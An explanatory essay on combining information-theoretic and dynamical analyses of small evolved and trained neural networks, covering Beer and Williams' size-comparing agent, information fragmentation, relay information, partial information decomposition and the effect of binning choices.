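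## The case for joining information with dynamics

The traces of the model worm showed that the neuron AIYR carries little information about salt, but Izquierdo and colleagues had to examine the neuron's settings to find out why. Some researchers think the two methods generally complement each other in this way. A trace shows what information a component carries about the stimulus, and when. The equations of motion, which give the rate at which each neuron's activity changes, show how the component comes to carry that information. On this view each explanation is partial, and Beer argues that researchers therefore shouldn't ask which approach to cognition is right.

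Dynamical systems theory treats a network's activity as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The network's equations determine the path the point follows, called its trajectory. An attractor is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that nearby trajectories approach, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. A bifurcation occurs when a changing input creates or destroys an attractor.

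### An agent that compares two sizes

In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams applied both kinds of analysis to a simulated agent that moves left and right while two objects fall towards it, first a cue and then a probe. The agent must catch the probe if it is smaller than the cue and avoid it otherwise. This task, called relational categorisation, requires memory because the cue has gone by the time the agent has to decide.

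The agent's neurons follow differential equations much like the model worm's. Each voltage leaks back towards rest while the sensors and the other neurons push it up or down. An evolutionary search set the parameters by rewarding success at the task, without assuming how the agent should do it.

A small example shows what information the task requires. Suppose the cue has size 2 or 4 and the probe has size 1, 3 or 5, with all six combinations equally likely. The agent should catch the probe in three of them, so the correct decision has an entropy of 1 bit. The probe's size alone gives 0.67 bits about the decision, since only a probe of size 3 leaves doubt. An agent with no memory could therefore be right five times out of six. The cue's size alone gives only 0.08 bits, but it gives the remaining 0.33 bits to an observer who already knows the probe's size.

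The choice of variable also matters. Mutual information is symmetric, so a neuron that signals only the correct decision carries just 0.08 bits about the cue's size. The neuron's trace for the cue would be almost flat, even though its activity depends on the memory of the cue.

Beer and Williams therefore computed the information the neurons carried about the sizes of two falling objects, a cue and then a probe, and about their relative size. The agent they analysed watches the cue passively. As the cue falls, information about its size rises and fades in different neurons, and the traces show which neurons still hold it at the end. As the probe falls, the traces show the memory of the cue's size combining with the new input to form information about relative size.

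### Storing the size in neurons or in the body's position

Some successful agents keep the cue's size in their position rather than in their neurons. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (Candadai, 2021) describes agents that move away from the cue by a distance that depends on its size. Their position then carries near-perfect information about the size, and they perform about as well as agents with other strategies.

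In the equations, a neuron's voltage leaks but the agent's position does not, which suggests why position makes a good memory. The network needs some arrangement of connections to hold a value, but the agent stays where it is if the motors pushing left and right balance, even if every neuron returns to the same state. When the probe falls, the sensors detect it from a position that depends on the cue, and this brings information about the cue's size back into the network.

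Traces of the neurons alone could fall to zero between the two objects and then rise again, without showing where the information had been held. A trace of the body's position would show that. The strategies also fail under different disturbances, since resetting the neurons between the objects would erase a memory held in voltages, while pushing the agent sideways would disturb one held in position.

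### How one attractor becomes two

The traces locate the memory and the decision, but they do not show how the stored size and the visible size together produce a choice. To explain this, Beer and Williams examined the neurons' trajectories. Early in the probe's fall, every trajectory heads towards a single attractor. Later there are two attractors, and the trajectories split into one group that ends in catching and another that ends in avoiding.

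The sensory input keeps changing as the probe falls and the agent moves, so Beer and Williams found these attractors with what they call a quasistatic approximation. They froze the input at one moment, worked out where the neurons would settle if it stayed constant, and repeated this for successive moments. The neurons may never reach any of these attractors, but at each moment the attractors show which way the neurons are heading.

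A single invented neuron can make the whole comparison. Let it excite itself, so that its voltage follows

dV/dt = −V + 8σ(V − 4) + I

where σ is the S-shaped output curve from the worm model and I is the input from the probe. When I is 0, the neuron has two attractors, at voltages of about 0.2 and 7.8. A threshold at V = 4 separates them. From any voltage above it the neuron rises, and from any voltage below it the neuron falls.

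The input moves the threshold. Suppose a larger probe gives a lower input, and a cue of size 2 leaves the neuron at 3.5 while a cue of size 4 leaves it at 4.5.

| Probe size | Input I | Threshold | After cue of size 2 (V = 3.5) | After cue of size 4 (V = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.08 | Rises: catch | Rises: catch |
| 3 | 0 | 4.00 | Falls: avoid | Rises: catch |
| 5 | −0.8 | 4.92 | Falls: avoid | Falls: avoid |

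The cue sets the voltage, the probe sets the threshold, and the neuron gives the right answer in all six cases. It compares the two sizes without having a separate signal for each.

Two attractors exist only while the input is between about −1.07 and 1.07. At an input of −2, there is just one, and both voltages drift down towards it. If the input returns to the middle range soon enough, the new threshold lies between the two voltages. If it returns too late, both are below the threshold and the memory is lost. Timing matters in the same way for any agent that holds the cue's size in its neurons while they all move towards one attractor.

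### Relating bits to trajectories

Beer and Williams proposed a framework for relating the informational and dynamical descriptions. Both start from the same set of trials, so each trajectory can be labelled with the sizes that produced it. At any moment, the mutual information between a neuron and a size measures how well the neuron's position on its axis identifies that size. A trace therefore summarises the geometry of all the trajectories together. In the agent they analysed, one neuron carries the most information about relative size while the trajectories for catching and avoiding are furthest apart.

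In the invented neuron, the information changes as follows, provided that the final measurement records only whether the neuron ended high or low:

| | About the cue's size | About the probe's size | About the correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the probe | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.08 bits |
| After the decision | 0.08 bits | 0.67 bits | 1 bit |

The traces would show a memory turning into a decision. The equation explains the change, since trajectories that start from different cues but finish on the same side of the threshold converge. It also predicts untested cases, such as a cue that leaves the neuron at 3.9.

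A single trial has a trajectory but no mutual information, because mutual information also depends on what the neuron does in other trials. If every probe had size 1, the same neuron would always end high and carry no information about the decision, even though each trajectory would be the same as before.

Conversely, different dynamics can produce the same trace. One neuron might hold a bit for ten seconds because it has two attractors, and another because its voltage leaks very slowly. Over those ten seconds their traces could be identical. But after a small push, the neuron with two attractors would return to where it was, while the leaky one would keep most of the error. Over a longer delay, the leaky neuron would also lose the bit first.

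### Bias and saturation beneath the worm's traces

The equations also explain a pattern in the model worm's traces. AIYL carried information about the full range of salt changes, while AIYR carried information about only the largest increases. Izquierdo and colleagues found that the synapses from the sensors onto the two neurons have similar strengths and the same signs. The difference in information comes from the bias θ, which is far more negative in AIYR.

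The output curve is S-shaped, with flat ends near 0 and 1. The middle of its slope is at V = −θ, so a negative bias shifts the curve to the right. AIYL's slope is nearly centred on the voltages the sensors can produce, while AIYR's curve is so far to the right that nearly all of those voltages fall on its flat lower end.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that salt changes move the voltage of both neurons evenly between −5 and 5, and that one neuron has a bias of 0 and the other a bias of −8.

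| Salt change | Voltage | Output with bias 0 | Output with bias −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest decrease | −5 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Half the largest increase | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.004 |
| Largest increase | 5 | 0.993 | 0.047 |

With outputs sorted into 50 equal bins, the neuron with a bias of 0 carries about 5.0 bits of information about the salt change, and the shifted neuron carries about 0.5. In the shifted neuron, 91% of the changes produce an output in the lowest bin. The two neurons' voltages are identical, so all the missing information is present inside the shifted neuron but does not reach its output.

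This is also why the gap junction between the AIY neurons cannot correct their imbalance. The junction acts on voltages, and the imbalance does not come from a missing voltage in AIYR. When Izquierdo and colleagues blocked the junction, the imbalance didn't change.

The AIZ neurons have similar biases, so a voltage that puts one on the sloped part of its output curve also puts the other there. The voltage that reaches AIZR through its gap junction therefore changes that neuron's output.

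The equations show how the AIZ junction can have a larger effect than the AIY junction although it is weaker. If synapses alone would bring two joined neurons to voltages E₁ and E₂, the junction brings the second neuron to

V₂ = [(1 + g)E₂ + gE₁] / (1 + 2g)

where g is the junction's strength. A fraction g/(1 + 2g) of the first neuron's drive therefore crosses to the second. With g = 2 the fraction is 0.40, and with g = 0.5 it is 0.25. Now let the first neuron's drive rise by 1. If the strong junction leads to a neuron that is 8 units below the middle of its slope, the output rises by 0.00016. If the weak junction leads to a neuron at the middle of its slope, the output rises by 0.062, over 300 times as much.

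A prediction based on connection strengths alone would therefore have been wrong for both pairs. For a small signal, the effect of a synapse is its strength multiplied by the slope of the sending neuron's output curve, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. The slope depends on the neuron's voltage at that moment, so it can change while the connections stay the same. This may help explain why, in work by Vasu and Izquierdo that Candadai reports, one network with fixed parameters showed different patterns of transfer entropy in different contexts and used them to perform several tasks.

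The gates in the SMB motor neurons, which open and close with the rhythm of the head swing, also depend on a shifted curve. Because of the shift, one end of the rhythm's range lies on the curve's slope and the other on a flat part.

The shift is essential to steering. Let the rhythm add r to the dorsal neurons' input and −r to the ventral neurons', and let salt add a small amount s to both. Leaving out the neurons' connections to themselves and any delay, the difference between a dorsal and a ventral output changes by about

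s × [σ′(θ + r) − σ′(θ − r)]

where σ′ is the slope of the curve. The slope is the same at equal distances on either side of the middle. If the curve were centred, with θ = 0, the two terms would be equal at every phase and a small change in salt would never turn the neck. Each motor neuron would still carry information about salt, so its trace would look promising, but the worm could not use that information to steer. With θ = 3 and r = −3, the two slopes are 0.25 and 0.002, and almost the whole dorsal signal reaches the neck.

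### Attractors and mutual information in trained networks

Researchers have also combined the two analyses in networks trained by other methods. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to report, after a delay, whether one of two noisy signals was positive or negative. A context cue indicated which signal to judge and which to ignore. Some networks were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the connections according to reward, and others by supervised learning, which adjusts them according to the correct answers.

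Kononov and colleagues held each stimulus on for a long time and recorded what pattern of activity the network settled into, much as Beer and Williams froze the sensory input. Networks trained by reinforcement often settled into a lasting oscillation, especially when the signals were weak, while those trained by supervision nearly always settled into a constant pattern. Starting the training from a wider range of connection strengths made oscillations much more common with reinforcement but had almost no effect with supervision.

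The two possible decisions correspond to two attractors, which are absent before training. Accuracy stays at 0.5, no better than guessing, until the single attractor for decisions splits in two. At about the same time, two opposing groups of neurons appear, one active for positive signals and the other for negative ones. Of the remaining neurons, some are active for any nonzero signal and others stay silent, making four groups in all. The two opposing groups were about equal in size after reinforcement learning but usually unequal after supervised learning, although the networks were similarly accurate.

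Kononov and colleagues grouped the neurons by their part in the attractors, then checked the groups by computing the mutual information between each neuron and the sign of the relevant signal. The check supported the two opposing groups. It also showed that the group active for any signal contains subgroups with opposite preferences, which the dynamical criterion had not separated.

Mutual information alone could not have identified the neurons' preferences, because a neuron that fires only for positive signals and one that fires only for negative signals can carry the same number of bits. Their activity is needed to tell them apart. The timing of the split fits the idea that the second attractor makes the decision possible, but this is only a correlation. The opposing groups appear at the same time, so the learning curves are not enough to separate the contributions of the attractor and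 the groups.

### What philosophers have concluded from these agents

The philosophical debate began with a stronger claim, that dynamics should replace information processing as an account of the mind. In 1995 Timothy van Gelder argued for an alternative to the computer model of the mind, using the example of the governor that regulates a steam engine. The engine spins a spindle with hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Because the arms and the engine affect each other continuously, van Gelder thought that the process had no separate steps to call computations, and that "representation" was too simple a notion for the relationship between the arms and the engine.

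Some philosophers of science have since used Beer's agents to argue that smooth equations do not settle the matter. Even the standard model of the governor treats the engine's speed as fixed in one equation and changing in another. A dynamical model, like a computational one, involves choices about how to divide up a system.

They also point to an agent that Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer described in 2007. It had to learn which of two smells currently predicted edible food, and relearn this whenever the rule reversed. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. After each smell or reward, the neurons' activity fell into one of a few clusters, and the researchers could summarise the agent as a machine that steps between a few states. The equations are continuous, but the steps are not arbitrary, because they correspond to regions that the dynamical analysis finds independently. But the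 summary covers only the agent's normal operation and is not equivalent to the equations.

The informational and dynamical accounts are less directly related in the agent that compares sizes. Measuring information requires comparing trials, while a trajectory belongs to one trial, so the informational account is not simply the dynamical one with details removed. These philosophers conclude that dynamical models will not replace computational ones, and that the agent and task determine which description is useful.

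Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue in *Minimal model explanations of cognition* that models like these agents can correct mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations, and can also provide genuine dynamical explanations. The agent that stores a size in its position illustrates the first point, since it remembers the size without keeping it in its neurons. Beer makes only a modest claim for dynamics in general, writing in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is "too weak" to be a scientific theory of anything.

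The most serious objection to drawing lessons about minds from these agents concerns noise. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a set of notes by a specialist in nonlinear dynamics, expresses deep suspicion of attempts to explain decision-making with a noiseless model of only eight dimensions. With a probe of size 3, the voltage of the invented neuron above starts just 0.5 from the threshold, so a random disturbance slightly larger than 0.5 could reverse the decision. An evolutionary search without noise can produce margins that no living neuron could maintain. This is a strong reason to doubt that a brain decides in the same way, though the explanation of the agent still holds because its equations are complete.

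*The Place of Time in Cognition* objects more broadly, arguing that the disagreement is less about time than about the goals of psychology and about multiple realisability, the idea that physically different systems can be in the same cognitive state. It also argues that the dynamicists' goals are unlikely to lead to a robust psychological theory. Among the agents that compare sizes, for example, an account of attractors in one agent's neurons doesn't apply to another that stores the size in its position, whereas "it keeps the cue's size until the probe arrives" is true of both. But we couldn't predict from that shared description that a sideways push would make only one of them forget.

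## The case for measuring groups of neurons

An agent that uses its position to remember a size stores that information outside its neurons. Information can also be inside the network but missing from every individual neuron's trace, because only a combination of neurons holds it. Bohm and colleagues found this repeatedly in networks they evolved, and they argue for measuring groups of neurons as well as single ones.

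The simplest case is the earlier example of synergy, in which two neurons match for one stimulus and differ for the other. The logical operation behind it is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose one neuron holds a random bit, the key, and a second neuron holds the exclusive-or of the key and a one-bit message. Four cases are equally likely:

| Message | First neuron (key) | Second neuron |
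|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As before, each neuron alone carries 0 bits about the message, but the pair carries 1 bit, because an observer who reads both can recover the message by applying exclusive-or again. Cryptographers call this scheme a one-time pad, and Bohm and colleagues call information stored this way encrypted.

The encryption is perfect only if the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the key is 1 three quarters of the time, the second neuron alone carries 0.19 bits about the message, so its trace shows a faint signal.

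Single-neuron traces are most likely to mislead when a researcher follows one feature of a varied stimulus, or one item in a sequence. In the model worm, only the salt stimulus differed between runs, so any neuron whose output varied must have carried some information about salt. But even a deterministic network can encode a feature of its stimulus so that no single neuron carries information about it. Suppose the stimulus is −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely, and one neuron outputs 1 for positive values while another outputs 1 for −2 and 2. Each neuron carries 1 bit about the stimulus but no information about whether it belongs to the pair −2 and 1, which can be determined only from both outputs together.

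### Finding the smallest group that holds the information

Bohm and colleagues' method, information fragmentation analysis, works as follows:

1. Record the states of all the neurons together at each step, along with the feature of interest, such as the correct output.
2. For every non-empty group of neurons, compute the mutual information between the group's joint state and the feature, and divide it by the feature's entropy. A value of 1 means that the group predicts the feature perfectly.
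3. Arrange the values in a matrix, with a row for each feature and a column for each group.
4. In each row, find the smallest group with a value of 1. The number of neurons in it is the feature's fragmentation.
5. To draw the flow, make a second matrix that uses the inputs and neurons at one step to predict each neuron and output at the next. Draw an arrow to each neuron from every member of the group that predicts it, and label the arrow with the share of information that this member carries alone.

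The ON and OFF neurons from the first section each carry 1.5 of the 2 bits about their stimulus, a value of 0.75. Only the two together reach 1, so the stimulus has a fragmentation of 2. Researchers can also set a lower threshold, such as 0.75, at which either neuron would be enough and the fragmentation would be 1.

Sometimes several groups predict the same feature, but one may only mirror another that causes it. Bohm and colleagues rule out some groups by checking whether the wiring connects them to the feature, and they colour the arrows red where they are still unsure.

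### Encrypted memories

Bohm and colleagues evolved networks for two tasks. In the n-back task, a network reads one random bit per step and has to output the bits it read 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. The network has eight memory neurons, so there are 255 groups to test for each of the five outputs.

For this analysis they used Markov Brains, sparse networks of logic gates that each read two to four neurons and write to two to four. The neurons are always either 0 or 1, so the researchers needed no bins. Of 250 evolutionary searches, 100 produced a network with perfect performance. Bohm and colleagues present four of these, which range from simple to complex:

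| Network | Fragmentation of the five outputs | Encryption among the memory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1 | None: bits pass from neuron to neuron |
| 2 | All 1 | One cycle of encryption and decryption |
| 3 | Four outputs 1, one output 2 | Two cycles |
| 4 | Four outputs 1, one output 3 | Throughout the network |

Network 3 uses exclusive-or as a way to delay a bit. Call the older bit x and the next one y. One memory neuron stores x XOR y while another stores y. At the next step, the output combines them:

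(x XOR y) XOR y = x

While the bit is in storage, each neuron alone carries 0 bits about x. A researcher who plotted only the individual traces would see the information vanish and then reappear at the output. In the flow diagram, both arrows into the output are labelled 0. Exclusive-or combinations also cause errors in transfer entropy, and the flow measure of Venkatesh and colleagues accounts for these combinations.

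Network 2 shows that the choice of features matters too. A single memory neuron predicts each output, so the matrix for the outputs does not reveal the encryption. The encryption appears only in the flow diagram, which also covers how the memory neurons depend on one another.

Bohm and colleagues write that this cumbersome way of delaying a bit is not rare in their results. But the four networks were selected for their variety, so they can't show how common it is. Encryption isn't necessary, since network 1 performs just as well without it.

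### Blocks, and the cost of complex flow

In the second task, an agent moves left and right beneath a falling block that drifts sideways. The agent must catch blocks of size 2, and blocks of size 3 that drift to the right, and avoid the rest. Its four sensors have a gap in the middle, so it has to combine readings over time. Bohm and colleagues tested each network on 120 combinations of size, direction and starting position.

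This time the features were facts about the world, such as the block's size, its direction and whether the agent should catch it. Bohm and colleagues computed the matrices for the whole fall and again for its last quarter, when the agent had usually settled on an action. They give results for three Markov Brains that never made a mistake. Even in the last quarter, no group of memory neurons held complete information about many of these features. Bohm and colleagues suggest that the agents may store information in their position, or that the networks may discard it once they have selected a movement. In either case, measuring every group of neurons would not find the missing information.

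The flow diagrams were simpler for the last quarter of the fall than for the whole fall, although the wiring had not changed. In the simplest network, one memory neuron held the direction of movement and set the motors, and the sensors no longer provided any information about what the agent did. A single diagram for the whole fall would not show this change.

Bohm and colleagues then asked whether complex flow makes a network more fragile. They counted the arrows in each diagram, made 100 mutated copies of each network, and divided the copies' average score by the original's. Among networks with perfect scores, those with more arrows lost more of their performance.

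More complex Markov Brains might contain more gates, and therefore more genes for mutations to damage. To check this, Bohm and colleagues repeated the test on recurrent neural networks, in which every memory neuron receives a weighted sum of all the inputs and memories. These networks all have the same number of genes, yet they showed the same relationship. This is good evidence that complex information flow makes networks more vulnerable to mutations. The evidence that encryption in particular does so is weaker, because the number of arrows also rises when neurons combine signals without encrypting them.

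### Relay information

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for informative groups in networks that gradient descent had trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer, with 20 neurons between the image and the ten outputs. Some hidden neurons may carry information about the digit that never affects the answer, so Hintze and Adami measured what passes all the way through. They divided the hidden neurons into a candidate group Y_R and the remainder Y₀, and defined the group's relay information as

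I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀)

Here X_in is the digit in the image and X_out is the network's answer. The expression is the information that the digit, the answer and the group all share, beyond what the remaining neurons provide. If the hidden layer fully determines the answer, the expression reduces to the conditional mutual information I(X_in; X_out | Y₀).

Hintze and Adami tested the method on a control network assembled from ten small ones, each with two hidden neurons and trained to recognise one digit. The method correctly picked out the two neurons for each digit. In an ordinary network trained on all ten digits at once, they found that the information about each digit was spread across many neurons, and that the same neurons were used for several digits.

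Testing all 1,048,575 groups that can be formed from the 20 neurons took about 24 hours. Hintze and Adami therefore also used a greedy search, which starts with all 20 neurons and repeatedly removes the one whose removal reduces relay information the least, without putting any back. This search needs 210 tests and took about 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of groups had more relay information than the ones it found.

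The search can go wrong when different groups hold the same information. By Hintze and Adami's formula, if two neurons hold the same bit, the pair relays 1 bit, but either neuron alone relays 0 because the one outside the group already supplies the bit. Removing a copy from the group therefore reduces the relay information from 1 bit to 0, although Hintze and Adami write that removing a redundant neuron loses no information and so leaves the search without a reason to prefer one group to another. If two neurons encrypt a bit together, removing one leaves the relay information unchanged. The remaining neuron still relays the full bit, because the one outside reveals nothing by itself. It is therefore risky to infer, as Hintze and Adami do for the ordinary network, that neurons are redundant because removing them reduces relay information only a little.

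Disabling neurons is a more direct test of whether they matter. Hintze and Adami set the outputs of whole groups to 0 and measured how much worse the network became at recognising each digit. Larger groups tend to relay more information, and disabling them tends to do more damage, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of information from that of size. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the control network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The measure therefore tracks function, but less well in the kind of network that people train in practice.

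A follow-up by Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, applied relay information to 100 networks trained on digits at each of several rates of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout made digits share more neurons. At some rates it also made the networks harder to fool with slightly altered images, but the most resistant networks had less sharing.

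### Splitting the information between two neurons

Fragmentation gives the size of a group, but not how much of its information is redundant and how much is synergistic. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two neurons carry about a stimulus into four parts. One part is redundant, one is unique to each neuron, and one is synergistic:

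I(S;R₁) = Red + Unq₁

I(S;R₂) = Red + Unq₂

I(S;R₁,R₂) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

Researchers can measure the left-hand sides, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. For exclusive-or, the equations can still be solved if no part can be negative. Each neuron carries 0 bits on its own, so the redundant and unique parts are all 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. In most other cases, researchers have to add a definition of one of the parts, usually the redundancy.

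The ON and OFF neurons each carry 1.5 bits and together carry 2, so their redundancy must exceed their synergy by exactly 1 bit. The amount of each depends on how redundancy is defined. Williams and Beer took the smaller of the two neurons' specific information for each stimulus and averaged the results. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a popular alternative that takes the smaller of the two neurons' mutual information.

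| Definition of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to ON | Unique to OFF | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller specific information, averaged | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Smaller mutual information | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

The pair has no synergy under the first definition, but a quarter of its information is synergistic under the second. The first fits this example better because both neurons separate increases from decreases and each adds a distinction that the other lacks. Riedl and Rosas warn that the second may not be appropriate for variables that aren't Gaussian (bell-curved), although it still sets an upper limit on the redundancy.

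But the first definition, by Williams and Beer, has a well-known problem. Suppose two neurons hold independent random bits and the target is the pair of bits. The definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, where one would expect 1 unique bit from each neuron. It does so because the neurons provide equal amounts of information about every target value. Critics objected that two neurons can provide equal amounts of information without providing the same information.

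Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one. The main reason is that some properties which seem reasonable separately contradict one another. Three of them are:

- Independent neurons have no redundancy when the target is a copy of their states.
- Renaming the target's values changes nothing.
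- No part is negative.

The conflict appears when three neurons carry two independent random bits and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three bits. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target is a renamed copy of any pair. By the first two properties, no two neurons share any information about the target. Each neuron provides 1 bit, for a total of 3, but the target's entropy is only 2 bits, so some other part must be negative.

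Adding up redundancy feature by feature leads to another contradiction, even with just two neurons. Let the neurons again hold independent bits, and let the target consist of both. Suppose a researcher considers the exclusive-or of the bits first. Neither neuron alone carries information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once the exclusive-or is known, each bit determines the other, so the neurons share 1 bit about the rest of the target, and the total redundancy is 1 bit. If the researcher starts with the first neuron's bit instead, the second neuron carries no information about it, and once it is known, the first neuron has nothing to add, so the total is 0. Liardi and colleagues prove that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's original requirements and also make such totals agree.

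They advise choosing a measure to suit the question. The parts must be non-negative if a researcher treats them as amounts of information that could be transmitted, but they can be negative if the researcher treats them as changes in belief, where a negative value means misinformation. Some measures work only for discrete variables or only for two sources. Bohm and colleagues avoid the choice because fragmentation requires only the standard definition of mutual information.

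Despite these disagreements, the decomposition can reveal differences between networks that perform the same task. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* applied it to small recurrent networks trained on a generalised exclusive-or task, with five networks at each of four levels of difficulty. In some networks, one hidden neuron had more unique than synergistic information about the output, which suggests that these networks used a different strategy.

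### How many neurons one needs to read

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used the decomposition to ask how many neurons an observer has to read at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the correct answer. They call this average the representational complexity:

C = Σ (size of the part / total information) × m

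where m is the smallest number of neurons that reveals the part. If a layer has a separate neuron for each digit, C is 1. For information that only the whole layer reveals, C should equal the number of neurons. In practice it depends on the definition of redundancy. The definition that Ehrlich and colleagues chose gives 1.89 rather than 2 for an exclusive-or of two neurons with eight levels each.

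They trained a digit classifier 20 times from different random starting points. It had three layers of five neurons each, the largest layer size for which they could compute the full decomposition. They limited every neuron to a few activity levels during both training and analysis, so the levels were part of the network itself. Representational complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a larger network that classified colour photographs, complexity stayed level for about ten passes through the training data and then fell almost to 1.

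The complexity of the hidden layers also fell when Ehrlich and colleagues made the network output a binary code instead of using one output neuron per digit. It rose briefly, then dropped below 1.46, the complexity of the code itself. The difference between layers is less certain. A related measure by Reing and colleagues, which avoids the decomposition, fell only early in training and showed no consistent order among the layers.

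In the Bernstein Network's *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), Ehrlich explains the finding by saying that information is distributed across fewer neurons towards the output. This is easy to misread, because a complexity near 1 means that an observer needs only one neuron to get the information, and other neurons may have it too. In *Shannon observables* (2025), Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues trained a similar classifier and measured how many neurons separately provide the average piece of information about the digit. That number was higher in the two later five-neuron layers than in the first, in every run. So towards the output, an observer needs fewer neurons to read the information, but more neurons hold copies of it.

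### The cost of examining every group

The model worm's ten neurons form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty groups. Each extra neuron roughly doubles the number, so twenty neurons form over a million groups, and the 302 neurons of the living worm form about 8 × 10⁹⁰. To draw traces, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation for every group at every moment. The number of parts in a partial information decomposition grows even faster, from 7,579 for five neurons to over 7.8 million for six.

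Bohm and colleagues save time by testing the smallest groups first and stopping when one holds all the information. With ten neurons, this takes at most 55 tests if a pair is enough. The search finds the smallest sufficient group but leaves out larger groups that hold the same information separately. When no group is sufficient, as often happened in the block-catching task, the search has to test them all.

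Hintze and Adami estimate that their greedy search could handle 1,000 neurons in 24 hours, but the amount of data also limits how many neurons it can handle. They reduced each hidden neuron to two levels, so 20 neurons have over a million possible joint states, compared with 60,000 training images. They argue that the resulting errors are small for 20 neurons because there are only ten digits to distinguish. With 1,000 neurons, though, almost every image could produce a unique pattern, and the errors from having too few images would leave the search with little basis for deciding which neurons to remove first.

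Another approach is to analyse a small sample of neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues tried this with five neurons from a layer of ten and concluded that the results can be misleading. The sample misses any information that requires more than five neurons, which makes the layer look too simple. It can also make the layer look too complex, because information that seems to need two sampled neurons may be available from a single neuron outside the sample.

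The preferred method is to merge neurons into blocks and treat each block as one unit. If every block contains d neurons, the true complexity lies between the measured value and d times that value. For example, a measured complexity of 1.2 for blocks of two means the true value is between 1.2 and 2.4. This range is useful for small blocks but would be too wide to be much use for blocks of 100.

Gutknecht and colleagues give up the individual parts and compute two averages, for which all definitions of redundancy agree:

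r̄ = Σ I(Rᵢ;S) / I(R;S)

v̄ = Σ [I(R;S) − I(R₋ᵢ;S)] / I(R;S)

Here R is the whole set of neurons and R₋ᵢ is the set without neuron i. The first average, redundancy, is the number of neurons that separately provide a typical piece of information. The second, vulnerability, is the number of neurons that the information depends on, so that losing any one of them would destroy it. For ten neurons, computing both averages requires only 21 values of mutual information instead of 1,023.

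| Pair of neurons | Redundancy r̄ | Vulnerability v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 2 | 0 |
| ON and OFF neurons | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 2 |

Vulnerability also helps predict how much accuracy a network loses when a neuron fails. Gutknecht and colleagues disabled the neurons of their digit classifier one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the loss of accuracy and each neuron's contribution to v̄. They then trained networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron of a layer at every step. This cut the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold, and disabling one of its neurons reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% before.

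Averaging can make different arrangements look alike. If any two of three neurons together reveal a bit but no single neuron does, that bit adds nothing to either average. The bit is synergistic, because no neuron holds it alone, and also robust, because any one neuron can fail without destroying it. A researcher would have to examine the pairs to discover this. The averages also still require estimating the information in the whole set of neurons, which takes a lot of data when the set is large.

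If the goal is only to find a good subset, *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) gives a method for searching for the hidden neurons that best preserve the differences between a layer's activity patterns. The method doesn't use the correct answers, so the neurons it selects may preserve differences that are irrelevant to the task.

For the largest networks, researchers often examine only pairs of components. Riedl and Rosas describe work in which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy between pairs of attention heads, the components of language models that combine information from different words. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, and disabling the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. Riedl and Rosas point out that these results cover only pairs. A pairwise analysis of the fourth n-back network would miss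 the group of three neurons that one of its outputs depends on.

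## The case that the numbers depend on the measuring grid

Researchers have to count how often each state occurs, whether they measure one neuron or ten together. If the activity is continuous, they must choose bins before they can count. Critics argue that in a deterministic network this choice shapes the result as much as the network does. More data would not help, because the problem is what the measure means when nothing in the network is random.

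### Twelve bits in every layer

Suppose a network has twelve binary inputs and all 4,096 input patterns are equally likely. The entropy of the input is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. If the first layer responds differently to every pattern, an observer who reads the layer exactly can identify the pattern, so the layer carries 12 bits. Every later layer that keeps the patterns distinct also carries 12 bits.

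Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the code is to decode. If one layer copied the twelve inputs and the next gave each of the 4,096 patterns a different code at random, decoding the second layer would require a complete list, but both layers would carry 12 bits. The number of neurons doesn't matter either. A single neuron with 4,096 different output values carries 12 bits, though a measurement with 30 equal bins would show at most 4.9.

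Many networks keep their inputs distinct. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, by Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues, considers networks whose activation function, the curve that turns a neuron's total input into its output, always rises. Such a curve never gives two different totals the same output, and randomly chosen weights have zero probability of merging two input patterns. Training can therefore change every connection while the true information about the input stays at 12 bits.

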